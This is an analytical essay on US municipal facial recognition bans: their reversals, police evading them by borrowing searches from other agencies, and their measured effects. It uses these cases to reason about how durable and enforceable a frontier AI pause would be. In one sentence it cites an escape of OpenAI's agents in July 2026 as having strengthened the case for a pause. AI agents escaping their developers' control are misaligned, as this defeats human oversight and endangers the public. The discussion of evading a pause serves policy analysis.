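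Nobody showed the council that the ban had made the murders harder to solve. In a three-hour debate covered by WWL-TV, councilmember Lesli Harris asked the police for evidence that the software had made a difference before 2020 and told them, "you have no data sitting here today telling me that this actually works." The majority voted for the ordinance anyway. With killings at that level, a councilmember who refused the police a tool, even one that didn't work, risked blame for the next murder.

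Governing describes the New Orleans ban as a two-year measure that the city let expire, but the other accounts describe a vote to roll back part of it when it was less than two years old. The difference matters because opponents needed a majority to roll back the ban, whereas it would have expired if supporters had merely failed to win a majority to renew it.

The 2022 ordinance lets an officer investigating a listed crime ask the Louisiana State Police to run a photograph through their databases, but the council did not give the city's police their own software. Governing gives shootings, carjackings and rapes as examples of listed crimes. Insurance Journal counted 39 crimes at the time of the vote, and Governing later counted 47, including purse snatching. Officers may treat a match as a lead but may not use it to justify an arrest or a warrant.

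Two weeks after the vote the council passed a second ordinance meant to add "guardrails", but it did not require a judge's approval for each search, which had been one of the main ones. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the criminal court judges had said they wanted to know more about the technology before they took charge of approving its use. Harris and her colleague JP Morrell worried that the list of crimes would grow. A police spokeswoman told Government Technology, where Governing's article first appeared, that the department hoped to add crimes such as identity theft once the programme had proved beneficial.

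The biggest expansion came from outside the police department. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, has a network of cameras on homes and businesses. More than 200 of them could recognise faces, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), and the system sent the police a live alert whenever somebody on its watchlist walked past. The Washington Post described the arrangement in May 2025. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the arrangement broke the 2022 ordinance, which allowed facial recognition but not live facial recognition by a third party.

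The department cut off the alerts, first in the district that includes the French Quarter and a few weeks later across the city. But the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, said she would support a live programme run by the city, within limits, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. The council was soon considering Ordinance 35,137, which would authorise live use. Bolts, citing the Post, reported that it would have made New Orleans the first city in the country with a formal programme of this kind.

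The council postponed the matter several times before Oliver Thomas, one of the ordinance's proponents, withdrew it on 21 August 2025. Thomas was running for mayor, and his campaign said that the ordinance needed "further study on impacts" and that he also wanted to examine a new state law on federal immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

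The council never voted the ordinance down, so the national ACLU overstates the outcome when it calls the withdrawal the council's "ultimate refusal" to endorse Project NOLA's system. Action Network's *Stop Ordinance 35,137*, a campaign page, warned that the police were revising the text and could bring it back at any time. Edith Romero, who organises against surveillance in the city, credits the withdrawal to a coalition of immigrants, teachers and former prisoners. Romero says in Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance* that her side has had to mobilise continuously since it won the original ban.

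She and her allies were still campaigning in September 2026. That month, in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), Bruce Reilly of Voice of the Experienced asked the council and the mayor to pause the growth of surveillance. The council was willing to use a moratorium for other purposes. In January it had halted new data centres for a year, as WTOP News' *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026) reports.

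### Virginia and California

Virginia reversed its ban even faster, and apparently not because of crime. In 2021 Lashrecse Aird, a state delegate, introduced a bill after news broke that police in Norfolk had been using facial recognition without the mayor or most of the city council knowing. Senator Ryan McDougle toughened the bill, and the resulting law barred local and campus police from using the software directly. McDougle hoped the ban would prevent harm while legislators worked out something more detailed, and another legislator, James Leftwich, called it a "timeout".

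In 2022 Senator Scott Surovell sponsored a law that replaced the 2021 law. He told Government Technology that legislators had not discussed or vetted McDougle's amendments enough, and the new limits had surprised local police who were used to the software. The 2021 law also had a loophole that let the state police run searches for local departments. Surovell's law allows specified uses, such as identifying missing persons and dead bodies. It permits only products that a federal laboratory has rated at least 98% accurate across races and sexes in tests on good photographs.

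Surovell compared unease about facial recognition to the first reactions to police radar and expected people to get used to it. McDougle still thought officers should need a search warrant. Their dispute may have continued, because *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) cites a version of the statute that takes effect on 1 July 2026.

California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras lasted its full three years. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who co-sponsored it in 2019, told Government Technology that three years was the most his colleagues would accept. When it expired, a bill to renew it failed by two votes. Ting then stopped asking for a ban, which he thought would struggle to pass, and proposed rules for police use instead. The American Civil Liberties Union, his former partner, backed a rival bill that would have banned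 facial recognition in body cameras until 2034. The moratorium's end left the state with no rules on police use of facial recognition, as Ting pointed out in March 2023.

The three reversals therefore had different causes. A surge in murders led New Orleans councillors to give up their ban once keeping it seemed to require a sacrifice. Virginia's legislators were fixing a law they had passed in a hurry. In California, supporters of restriction fell just short of a majority the second time they needed one.

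### Proposition E in San Francisco

On 5 March 2024, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to chase cars, fly drones and install cameras. It won 54% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Mayor London Breed, who proposed it, had complained for years that the city's surveillance law "hobbled law enforcement". 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* claims that the ban on facial recognition "has been undercut into ineffectuality", largely because of Proposition E, but the text of the measure is less drastic than that.

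San Francisco's ban is section 19B.2(d) of the city's Administrative Code. It forbids every city department to obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition on city software or devices, or any information that such a system produces. It opens "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B", so it overrides any conflicting part of the chapter.

Proposition E left subsection (d) unchanged but made two changes to subsection (c). First, the police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy on it to the Board of Supervisors, and may keep using it after that unless the Board votes to stop them. This does not allow them to try out facial recognition for a year, because subsection (d) prevails over subsection (c). Second, police drones and public safety cameras are now exempt from all of chapter 19B. Commentators disagree about whether the ban still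 applies to this equipment, because the ban is itself part of that chapter.

Before the election, the City Attorney's Office thought the measure would let the police use drones and cameras with facial recognition, Mission Local (2024) reported. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that its lawyers thought the 2019 ban was clear and that the proposition did not change it. Two weeks after the vote, Cabrera (2024) advised the city on behalf of the City Attorney in *Implementation of Proposition E*. She wrote that using drones in vehicle pursuits was exempt from the whole chapter, "including the prohibition on use of facial recognition technology". She also wrote that public safety cameras were exempt from the chapter, but did not mention facial recognition when discussing them.

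The full text, in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), supports her point about drones. The measure exempts them a second time in a new chapter, 96I, which overrides any conflicting ordinance. Subsection (d) overrides only other parts of chapter 19B, so it cannot cancel the exemption in chapter 96I.

Cameras have no equivalent protection. The ban overrides subsection (c), which exempts them from the chapter as a whole, and the separate chapter on cameras exempts only their installation. Guariglia's side can also cite a clause under which the voters meant to change only the words that the measure marks as additions or deletions, and it marks none in the ban. His reading is therefore stronger for cameras than for drones, although a court might disagree.

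Whichever reading is right, an officer who runs a picture from a shop's security camera against a database of mugshots still breaks the law. That is the most common police use of facial recognition, and the ban on it stayed in place after a popular vote to loosen the rules around it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), which the Board approved 10 to 0 in December 2024, let departments report on their surveillance equipment every two years instead of every year, but did not change subsection (d). Aaron Peskin, who had sponsored the ban in 2019, proposed the amendments.

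In August 2026 the San Francisco police began using BriefCam, a program that condenses hours of video and picks out people and vehicles. Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reports that they bought a version without facial recognition because the city outlaws it, which suggests that they regard the ban as binding. Brian Hofer, who now runs the privacy group Secure Justice, told 48 Hills that he is suing the city for violating the ban, which he could hardly do if Proposition E had abolished it. Even without facial recognition, BriefCam can track a person from one place to another, and critics say it can filter people by height, gender and race, so privacy advocates call the purchase a workaround. A ban on facial recognition prevents less surveillance once other software can follow people without using their faces.

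### The refusals of 2026

In February 2026 the Milwaukee police gave up facial recognition under pressure from the city's Fire and Police Commission. A 2023 state law had taken away the commission's power to make police policy, but it could still issue directives to the chief. At a meeting on 5 February, a police inspector confirmed that officers were still using facial recognition by sending pictures to other agencies. Commissioner Bree Spencer called this unacceptable and said her trust was "diminished". Three commissioners spoke openly about ordering the chief to stop.

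The next day the department announced a moratorium on all use of the technology. Its chief of staff said it still believed that the software helped to catch violent criminals but recognised that public trust was "far more valuable", as reported in Jannene's *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The department also stopped trying, for the time being, to acquire its own system. A company called Biometrica had offered it free access in exchange for 2.5 million mugshots.

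Morales and Gutierrez, in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, describe years of organising by local groups, a letter of protest from 11 members of the city council and a unanimous vote against the technology by the Equal Rights Commission. They also show that the moratorium is fragile, because it is a directive that the chief can withdraw and it lasts only until the city completes a formal policy. The council can change such a policy by a two-thirds vote, but only after the police have written one. At the February meeting the chief suggested that facial recognition would almost inevitably become one of his department's tools. By the spring, neither the police nor the county sheriff, who had dropped her own talks with Biometrica, had reversed their decisions.

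Other cities turned against licence-plate readers, the type of device that made the error behind San Francisco's ordinance. These cameras record the plates of passing cars so that police can search for a vehicle later. Most of the disputed contracts were with Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. By August, nine California cities had cancelled Flock contracts that year, according to KALW's *Santa Clara court will decide if Flock suit proceeds* (2026).

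On 15 October the council in Tempe, Arizona, voted 6 to 1 to ban city departments from using or funding licence-plate readers, over the objections of the police chief and the police union. Tempe had shut down its network in August. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026) reports that employees who break the rule risk dismissal and civil or criminal penalties. The same month the council in Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously for a ban that also covers surveillance cameras whose footage could reach third parties. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* notes that the ordinance still needed the mayor's signature or a two-thirds vote to override her veto. The ordinance does not apply to the state or university police, who have their own readers.

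San Diego went further than most in giving up a tool whose benefits its police could list. The police said that 500 cameras had helped them solve 941 cases and make 706 arrests since 2023. Five months after a majority of the council had voted to continue the contract, news emerged that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a victim of domestic violence. In November the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police department's authorisation. The mayor, who had said in October that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals, chose not to veto the decision. This was not a ban, as KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* makes clear, and the cameras will stay up until the city and Flock agree on their removal.

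Licence-plate readers identify cars, so none of these votes restored a ban on facial recognition. But they are evidence that councils sometimes refuse surveillance even when they have something to give up, since San Diego and Tempe gave up equipment that their police wanted to keep. Political pressure had turned against surveillance since 2022, when New Orleans councillors were worried about murder. By 2026, San Diego councilman Stephen Whitburn said, many residents feared that the federal government would use the cameras to find and deport immigrants. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who co-sponsored Bloomington's ordinance, gave a similar reason. She admitted that losing the readers might hamper the police but said they had many other tools.

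Support for a frontier pause could shift just as quickly. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made it easier to argue for slowing down. A recession, or a report that a Chinese company had taken the lead, could make it harder, even if the danger were unchanged.

### Temporary and permanent moratoriums

Past moratoriums on technology seem either to have ended quickly, like the halt biologists called in 1974 to certain recombinant DNA experiments, or to have become lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium and ended up abandoning nuclear power. If AI followed the German pattern, a pause meant to be short could last for decades. Developers might never be able to prove that a new system was safe, and the longer the pause went on, the bigger the jump in capability people would fear when it ended.

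Facial recognition bans fit this division badly. California's moratorium and Virginia's "timeout" belong with the temporary measures, and a few of the city bans may turn out to be permanent. But New Orleans and San Francisco have each kept only part of their restrictions. New Orleans lifted its ban but kept some restrictions, and then backed away from authorising live use. San Francisco's ban is still in force, but it probably has a gap for drones that it did not have in 2019. The division also sorts moratoriums by how they ended, so nobody can use it to predict which type a new one will be.

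The wording of the measures would also have been a poor guide to how long they would last. California's moratorium had an end date and lasted three years. New Orleans and Virginia set no end date but replaced their rules after 19 months and about a year, respectively. An end date does mean that supporters must win a vote to keep the measure. California's moratorium lapsed because the renewal bill fell two votes short, even though the moratorium's co-sponsor thought the danger remained and no other safeguards existed. A temporary AI pause would end the same way unless it continued by default, for instance because lifting it required a vote.

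A six-month pause, like the one in the 2023 open letter, could probably survive this much political instability. Even Virginia's ban lasted about twice as long. A pause would be somewhat harder to sustain than this comparison suggests, because AI companies would lose money and researchers from the first day, whereas the councils felt little pressure to reverse themselves in the first few months. Still, a short pause mostly depends on getting the companies or governments to agree to it. Reversibility may even help with that, since Ting won votes for a three-year ban that he could not have won for a longer one.

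A prohibition on superintelligence might have to hold for decades, and the risk of reversal adds up over time and across countries. Suppose that *k* governments must all keep the prohibition, and that each has a probability *r* of abandoning it in any given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep it for *T* years is then

(1 − *r*)^(*kT*).

If three governments each had a 5% chance per year of abandoning a pause, a figure invented for illustration, the probability that all three kept it would be about 93% for six months but 21% for ten years. A single country that resumed training could defeat the purpose of the others' pause. City bans do not depend on one another in this way, and Boston's ban still bound the Boston police after New Orleans amended its own.

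The formula may be too pessimistic, because governments often change their minds for the same reasons and at the same time. When their risks are linked like this, they are more likely to all hold firm than the formula implies. Treaties are also harder to leave than city ordinances are to amend. A future council in Tempe can repeal the ban on plate readers by an ordinary vote. Proposition E is harder to undo. The supervisors need eight votes out of eleven to amend its new police chapter before 2027, and they cannot undo its changes to chapter 19B at all. Proposition E loosened the rules on surveillance, but the drafters of a pause could protect it in the same way.

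Lifting a facial recognition ban is also easier to undo than ending an AI pause. A council that allows the searches and regrets it can ban them again, much as Milwaukee's police chief banned them after years of use. If a pause lapsed long enough for somebody to train a dangerous system, a later ban on training would not remove that system. Large training runs take months, so a government that changed its mind quickly might still stop one in time. San Diego's council reversed itself in five months, but it was responding to misuse that had already happened.

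## Whether police obeyed the bans

Most of the city bans are probably still in force, but police in those cities may not have stopped using facial recognition. They can ask another agency or a private party to run the search for them, as Milwaukee's police did before their moratorium. Some bans permit this, and police in at least two cities whose bans forbid it did it anyway.

### Gaps in the wording

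In January 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies and governments, examined 17 of the bans. Its article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reported that officials in six of the cities said their police could still receive facial recognition results from outside. The six were Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

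Pittsburgh's ordinance says it "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government entity operates and maintains. A Pittsburgh officer therefore can't use a city system but can use another government's. Councilman Ricky Burgess pointed this out when the council passed the ban in September 2020. "This does not stop facial recognition," he said, and voted for it under protest. The bans in Boston, Madison and Alameda have similar wording. When Alameda passed its ban, an assistant city manager said the software could still help investigate a crime spree if the FBI was involved, since the city would not be paying for it or directly seeking it.

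A city has no authority over the FBI or the state police, but it can forbid its own officers to use results from those agencies' facial recognition systems. San Francisco did so, and Aaron Peskin's proposal already had that wording when Police Magazine (2019) described it a week before the vote. Some politicians, however, wanted officers to be able to use such results. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Miami detectives searched for rioters' faces in Clearview AI's database, the governor of Massachusetts, Charlie Baker, said such cases were the reason police needed the technology.

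Officials in the six cities described different gaps in their bans. A Madison police spokesman said officers could use facial recognition provided by businesses. Easthampton's police spokesman said officers there could use results from another police force but not from a business. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, thought her officers could use both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's law forbids the police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has "no carve-outs". Marlow's reading fits that wording better, because an officer who follows up a match is spending time on it. But officers will follow their chief's reading unless a court rules otherwise.

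Facial recognition results from businesses are especially hard to keep out of police work. Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had all used or tested the technology in their shops by 2021, and an officer who takes a call from a security guard may not know that software picked out the suspect. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police have trouble tracing where their tips come from. Portland, Oregon, partly addressed this by banning private use in places open to the public. Before the ban, the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could give police facial recognition evidence after robberies. In New Orleans, Project NOLA, a private organisation, ran the cameras that sent police live alerts. The chief public defender there said that the usual guardrails "are no longer there" when a private organisation does the work (The Marshall Project,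 2025).

### The San Francisco gun case

San Francisco's ban has no clause like Pittsburgh's, but the city's police received a match anyway. In 2020 they sent a bulletin asking other agencies to help identify a man in a photograph who was suspected of firing a gun. One recipient was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local departments. The centre searched for the face with a program called PhotoMatch and sent back a name.

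Mike Sena, the centre's executive director, told The Markup that San Francisco's ban did not apply to the centre. He said the centre ran a facial recognition search whenever it received an identification request, and that the worst thing he could do was "hold onto a potential match".

The search came to light in September 2020, after prosecutors brought a case. City officials insisted that the ban prevented the police from using the centre's identification. The police said that several officers had recognised the suspect on their own before the match arrived. If that is true, the match made no difference to the investigation, but once the search became a scandal the police had an obvious reason to say the officers had recognised him first. Their spokesman added that in future they would not be able to use any identification from facial recognition. In October Matt Cagle, the ACLU lawyer who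 had helped draft the ban, told Mother Jones (2020) that the police "had illegally used facial recognition", apparently meaning this case.

In the bulletin, as The Markup describes it, police asked who the man was but did not request a facial recognition search. Police forces send out such bulletins all the time, and if one recipient automatically searches every face it receives, the sender can get facial recognition results without requesting them. The city can forbid its officers to use the result, but once they have read the name, they can look for other evidence against that person and leave the match out of their report.

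### Requests to Daly City and Leander

Other San Francisco officers asked for facial recognition outright. In a letter to the Board of Supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described requests by two unnamed officers. In May 2020 "Officer A" sent pictures from two robberies and an assault to an analyst at a fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool information. In June 2021 "Officer B" sent pictures from a stabbing to an investigator at a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches found a match. Police eventually arrested the stabbing suspect after a San Francisco officer recognised him from an alert.

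Officer A may not have known the rule. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department first held training on it in September 2020, four months after his requests and the same month the gun case became public. Officer B had less of an excuse, because in January 2021 the department had sent all its members a bulletin saying that, with very narrow exceptions, they could not lawfully use facial recognition results from agencies outside the city either.

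The Washington Post brought these searches to national attention in May 2024. It found that San Francisco's police had requested at least five, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. The department's letter gives the same total if each of Officer A's three cases counts as one search. A police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, admitted to the Post that the requests broke the ban but said the officers had acted without permission. SFist, a local news site, notes that the department faced no consequences and that Sernoffsky would not say whether the officers faced any.

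The five searches listed in the letter found nobody, but the letter leaves out the gun case, in which a search returned a name. The letter covers only requests for facial recognition, and the bulletin in the gun case was not worded as one. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the Post that the police send out "be on the lookout" messages as an unspoken request for a search. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The gun case shows that such a message can lead to a search, but not that officers send them for that purpose. Officer B sent out three alerts about the stabbing alone. If Sena's centre searches every face it is asked to identify, it has probably run more than five searches for San Francisco, even if no other officer meant to break the ban.

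Police in Austin, Texas, had more success with searches run by another department. Austin forbids city employees to use facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, with some exceptions. The nearby suburb of Leander has no such rule, and its police had an account with Clearview AI. The Post found that Austin's police had made 13 requests to Leander's, some of which led to arrests. Officers wrote to David Wilson, a Leander officer whom Clearview recognised as an "influencer" for its product, and he emailed most of the results back.

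Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts, but Wilson ran the searches himself, so he did not need to share his. Hoan Ton-That, then the company's head, promised that it would also try to stop customers from passing on results. Austin's government said that it had not known of the complaint about borrowed searches and that investigations were under way. Austin's ban, unlike Pittsburgh's, was already worded broadly enough to make the borrowed searches illegal, but an officer could still get one by email.

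### The Secure Justice lawsuit

San Francisco's ordinance lets private groups enforce it. A group that finds a violation must notify the city, which has 30 days to correct it. If the city does nothing, the group can sue and recover its legal fees, as 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) explains. Brian Hofer's group, Secure Justice, sent the police such a notice in June 2023 and sued the city in July 2024.

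The lawsuit alleges that the police outsourced facial recognition to Daly City and to Sena's centre. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* adds that the suit accuses the police of leaving several cases out of their annual reports. Much of the complaint concerns other parts of the ordinance. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that Secure Justice says the police failed to submit 42 policies on their use of surveillance equipment. By this account the police had admitted to six violations of the ban, one more than the Post counted, and the sixth may be the gun case. Secure Justice wants a court order against further use, and wants the Department of Police Accountability, the city agency that investigates complaints against officers, to audit the past five years. The audit might produce the first reliable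 count of violations.

More than two years later the suit seems to be unresolved. The Voice of San Francisco described it as ongoing in autumn 2025, and in summer 2026 Hofer told 48 Hills that his group was "presently litigating". In 2020 the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had sued under the same ordinance over the police's use of private cameras to watch protests, but they lost in the trial court and on appeal.

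On 30 September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win such cases. Dorsey said the awards encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and accused Hofer, who helped write the ordinance, of trying to profit from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that private lawsuits are essential because officials assigned to supervise other officials rarely have the resources to do it.

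The San Francisco Controller's Office reported in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) that no single body checks whether departments follow the city's surveillance technology ordinance. If a department does not disclose a complaint about itself, neither the supervisors nor the public can find out about it. The auditors also noted that the district attorney and the sheriff are largely exempt from the ordinance, and listed facial recognition software among the exempt technologies of both. A police officer who wanted a facial recognition search might therefore be able to get one from another city office, although the auditors did not report that anyone had done this.

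### How many searches the bans prevented

The known cases are a minimum, because police often hide their use of facial recognition even where it is legal. Miami's police used it to arrest protesters but wrote in their reports only that they had identified them by "investigative means", and some defence lawyers learned the truth from NBC reporters. Prosecutors in many places do not have to tell defendants about a facial recognition search. San Francisco's supervisors received the list of requests almost three years after the first request. The police department published that list as an addendum to its 2022 reports. Its list of surveillance reports for 2023 and 2024 seems to have no later addendum, which would mean that either the requests stopped or nobody reported them.

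Improper searches are easier to count when a database records who uses it, as the San Francisco police's licence-plate reader database does. In May 2026 an audit found nearly 300 improper inquiries in that database over the previous year, 48 Hills reports. The San Francisco Standard had already reported that agencies from other states had made more than 1.6 million searches, in breach of California law. When police ask another agency to run a face search, the only record in their own city may be an email. Plate searches are far more routine than face searches, so the plate figures are no reason to assume that millions of face searches are hidden. But the Post's count of five includes only requests that the police disclosed, and the true number could be many times higher.

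SFist concluded that San Francisco's ban "may have been a sham". The police did evade it easily and with little apparent penalty. Supporters can reply that a handful of requests is few for a large police department, and that far more than two officers would have been caught if most had ignored the rule. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with stopping the police from scanning faces around the 2020 protests, when they were already watching through hundreds of private cameras. The ACLU is not neutral, because it helped write the ban.

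San Francisco's police are known to have asked other agencies to run five facial recognition searches between the start of the ban and February 2023. If only one in ten such requests came to light, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the total would be 50, or a little more than one a month. A large department with its own system would probably run more than that. But nobody knows what San Francisco's police would have done without a ban. They were not using facial recognition when the supervisors voted on the ban, so the few searches since then do not represent a decline. Measuring the ban's effect would require a comparison with similar cities that never passed one, but no source gives total use in both groups.

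San Francisco's ban probably prevented routine use. The department has not bought a facial recognition system for its officers, and in 2026 it chose a version of BriefCam without facial recognition, at a time when police elsewhere could subscribe to Clearview. The ban did not stop individual officers from requesting results from others by email. It is less certain that the bans in Pittsburgh and Madison prevented routine use, because police there could legally receive results and had no reason to hide it.

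### Leaks in a frontier pause

Police can borrow searches easily because forces that are free to use the software already have it, want to help their neighbours and can send the result in a message. Companies could evade a frontier pause that bound only some developers in a similar way. A company under the pause could ask a foreign partner to train a model and send it a copy, or rent computers in a country without the rule. It could also train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one built elsewhere. A law that banned only training within a country's borders would have the same gap as Pittsburgh's ordinance. Legislators could also forbid companies to obtain such models or their output, but Austin's police borrowed searches even though the city's ban covered them.

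An AI pause would be harder to get around this way, however, because somebody outside the pause would first have to train the model. Clearview claimed in 2020 that more than 2,400 police agencies had licensed its software, so an officer had many agencies to ask. Few organisations could train a frontier model, and a pause that bound all of them and their chip suppliers would leave far fewer outsiders able to provide one. Crockford similarly said that a federal ban on police use would work better than local ones.

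A pause would also need faster detection than San Francisco managed. If developers reported their own violations and regulators learned of them almost three years later, a six-month pause would be long over. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that San Jose oversees its plate readers better because the city's privacy office reviews the access logs to check that police have followed the rules. The equivalent for a pause would be inspectors who examine data centre records during a training run.

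Enforcers of a frontier AI pause would have to catch nearly every violation that mattered. The harm from illegal facial recognition searches grows roughly with their number, so a ban that prevents 95 out of 100 removes most of the harm, although one false match can still put an innocent person in jail. But a single forbidden training run could produce a model that others copy and use for years. If developers wanted to carry out 20 such runs, and the rule stopped each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the expected number that went ahead would be only one, but the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

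Some forbidden runs would be more dangerous than others, but this calculation treats them all the same. A run slightly above the permitted size might add little to what existing models can do, and a developer hiding from inspectors would probably have to use less hardware than one working openly. A pause meant to gain time for writing safety rules could survive a few small violations, much as San Francisco's ban survived those by Officers A and B. But one successful violation would defeat a prohibition on superintelligence, so a rate of obedience that would count as a success in policing might still be too low.

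## What refusing facial recognition cost

San Francisco gave up very little when it banned facial recognition. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* says the city's police were not using the technology in 2019, although they had been trying it. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says the city claimed to have stopped testing in 2017. But the police had acquired face-matching software from DataWorks Plus, under a contract due to run until 2020. They let the contract lapse after a 90-day trial, apparently in January 2019, and dismantled the servers. The ban inconvenienced other city staff more than it did the police, and the city had to amend it after realising that employees could no longer use smartphones.

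Police in several other places were already using facial recognition when their bans passed. In Massachusetts, local police can send a photograph to the state's transport department, which compares it with photos on driving licences and other state identity cards. The ACLU obtained the emailed requests, and *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate economics thesis, compared them with the list of cities and towns that later passed bans. Officers in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had used the system, but no use was reported in Northampton, Easthampton, Springfield or Worcester. Boston had claimed that its police never used facial recognition. The emails disprove this, but they don't show that the police relied on it, and Boston's ban still let officers receive results from other agencies.

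New Orleans also had an established practice to give up. ACLU of Louisiana's *Revelations underscore the need for greater transparency* describes nearly 50 pages of emails in which the city's police asked the state police for facial recognition searches. The emails date back to 2018, and one explains how to fill in the state's standard request form.

Police can use facial recognition thousands of times and still lose little when they give it up. The heaviest documented use ended because of California's moratorium, which covered handheld devices as well as body cameras. Police and federal agents around San Diego had scanned 65,500 faces with phones and tablets and compared them with 1.8 million mugshots. The San Diego police ran 8,000 of those scans in 2018, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down* reports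 that no agency seems to have tracked the system's performance, that it apparently led to no arrests, and that senior police officials reacted mildly when it closed.

### What the searches achieved in New Orleans

New Orleans has better records than most cities, because the council made the police report their searches after it relaxed the ban in 2022. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) gives the first results, compiled by the council's consultant, AH Datalytics. Between 1 October 2022 and 1 July 2023, officers made 15 requests. They cancelled one after identifying the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because it concerned identity fraud rather than violence.

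The remaining 13 searches produced a possible name in five cases. Two were bad matches. In another case, a homicide, police arrested a different man after noting that the person the software suggested had not been in the area. The last two cases were still open. Police had not arrested anyone the software matched.

Thirteen searches are too few to show that the software is useless. If each search had a one in ten chance of leading to an arrest, 13 searches would produce no arrests about a quarter of the time, since 0.9¹³ is about 0.25. If the chance were one in five, that would happen only about 5% of the time. The figures therefore suggest that the software doesn't regularly solve cases, but it could still solve one occasionally.

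Later counts are similar. A federal audit of the department, quoted by ASIS International, reviewed 19 requests from 2023 and found one match that had helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because results took too long and earlier requests had seldom produced a match. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) reported that the official process had contributed to only one arrest since October 2022.

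Some of that delay comes from the safeguards, since the state's examiners return a match only if at least two of them agree. Project NOLA's live alerts went straight to officers' phones, and the group claims its cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests from early 2023. *Face Value* (Schirm, 2025), a local television report, credits the system with helping to close major cases and even prevent violence.

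The Post could not verify the number of arrests, because the city does not track them and Project NOLA publishes only some of its cases. A police sergeant told the paper that the group's founder sometimes overstates his technology's role. But even if only half of the 34 claims are true, live alerts led to many more arrests than the official searches did. A city that refuses live facial recognition may therefore give up more than one would estimate from New Orleans's official figures. Nobody knows how many innocent people officers stopped because of the alerts.

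By May 2025 violent crime in New Orleans was at historic lows, according to a crime analyst quoted by the Post. The search process had contributed to one arrest, so it can't explain much of the fall since 2022, when a surge in murders led the council to relax its ban.

Detroit's police sharply cut their use of facial recognition without a ban. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, BridgeDetroit reports, after a legal settlement tightened the rules. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department has no figures on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction, so whether the city solved fewer crimes as a result is unknown.

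### Studies of the effect on crime

Crime statistics can show an effect that police records miss. If criminals expect the software to identify them, for example, some of them may decide not to commit a crime. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. A researcher takes the change in crime in cities that adopted the technology and subtracts the change over the same period in cities that did not. Writing *A* for the average crime rate in the adopting cities and *B* for the rate in the others, the estimated effect is

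(*A*after − *A*before) − (*B*after − *B*before).

The subtraction removes national trends, but the result is right only if crime in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology.

The best published evidence for a benefit is a 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*. They applied this method to 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and felony violence fell where police had adopted facial recognition. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. In a newspaper article about their research, Thaddeus Johnson and his colleague Natasha Johnson wrote that facial recognition "saves lives" when police use it responsibly.

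If that is right, a ban would let some people die who would otherwise have lived. But police departments choose when to adopt facial recognition, and a department that buys it may also be buying cameras or hiring analysts. The researchers tested whether crime had followed similar trends in both groups before adoption, but this test can't rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time as adoption. They also found larger reductions in cities that adopted the software earlier, which they take as a sign that the benefits grow over time. That result is odd, because the software was much less accurate in the early years, and it would also appear if the early adopters were better-run departments.

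Whether police facial recognition harms the people arrested is also unsettled. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 1,136 cities, linked police use of the software to greater racial disparity in arrests.

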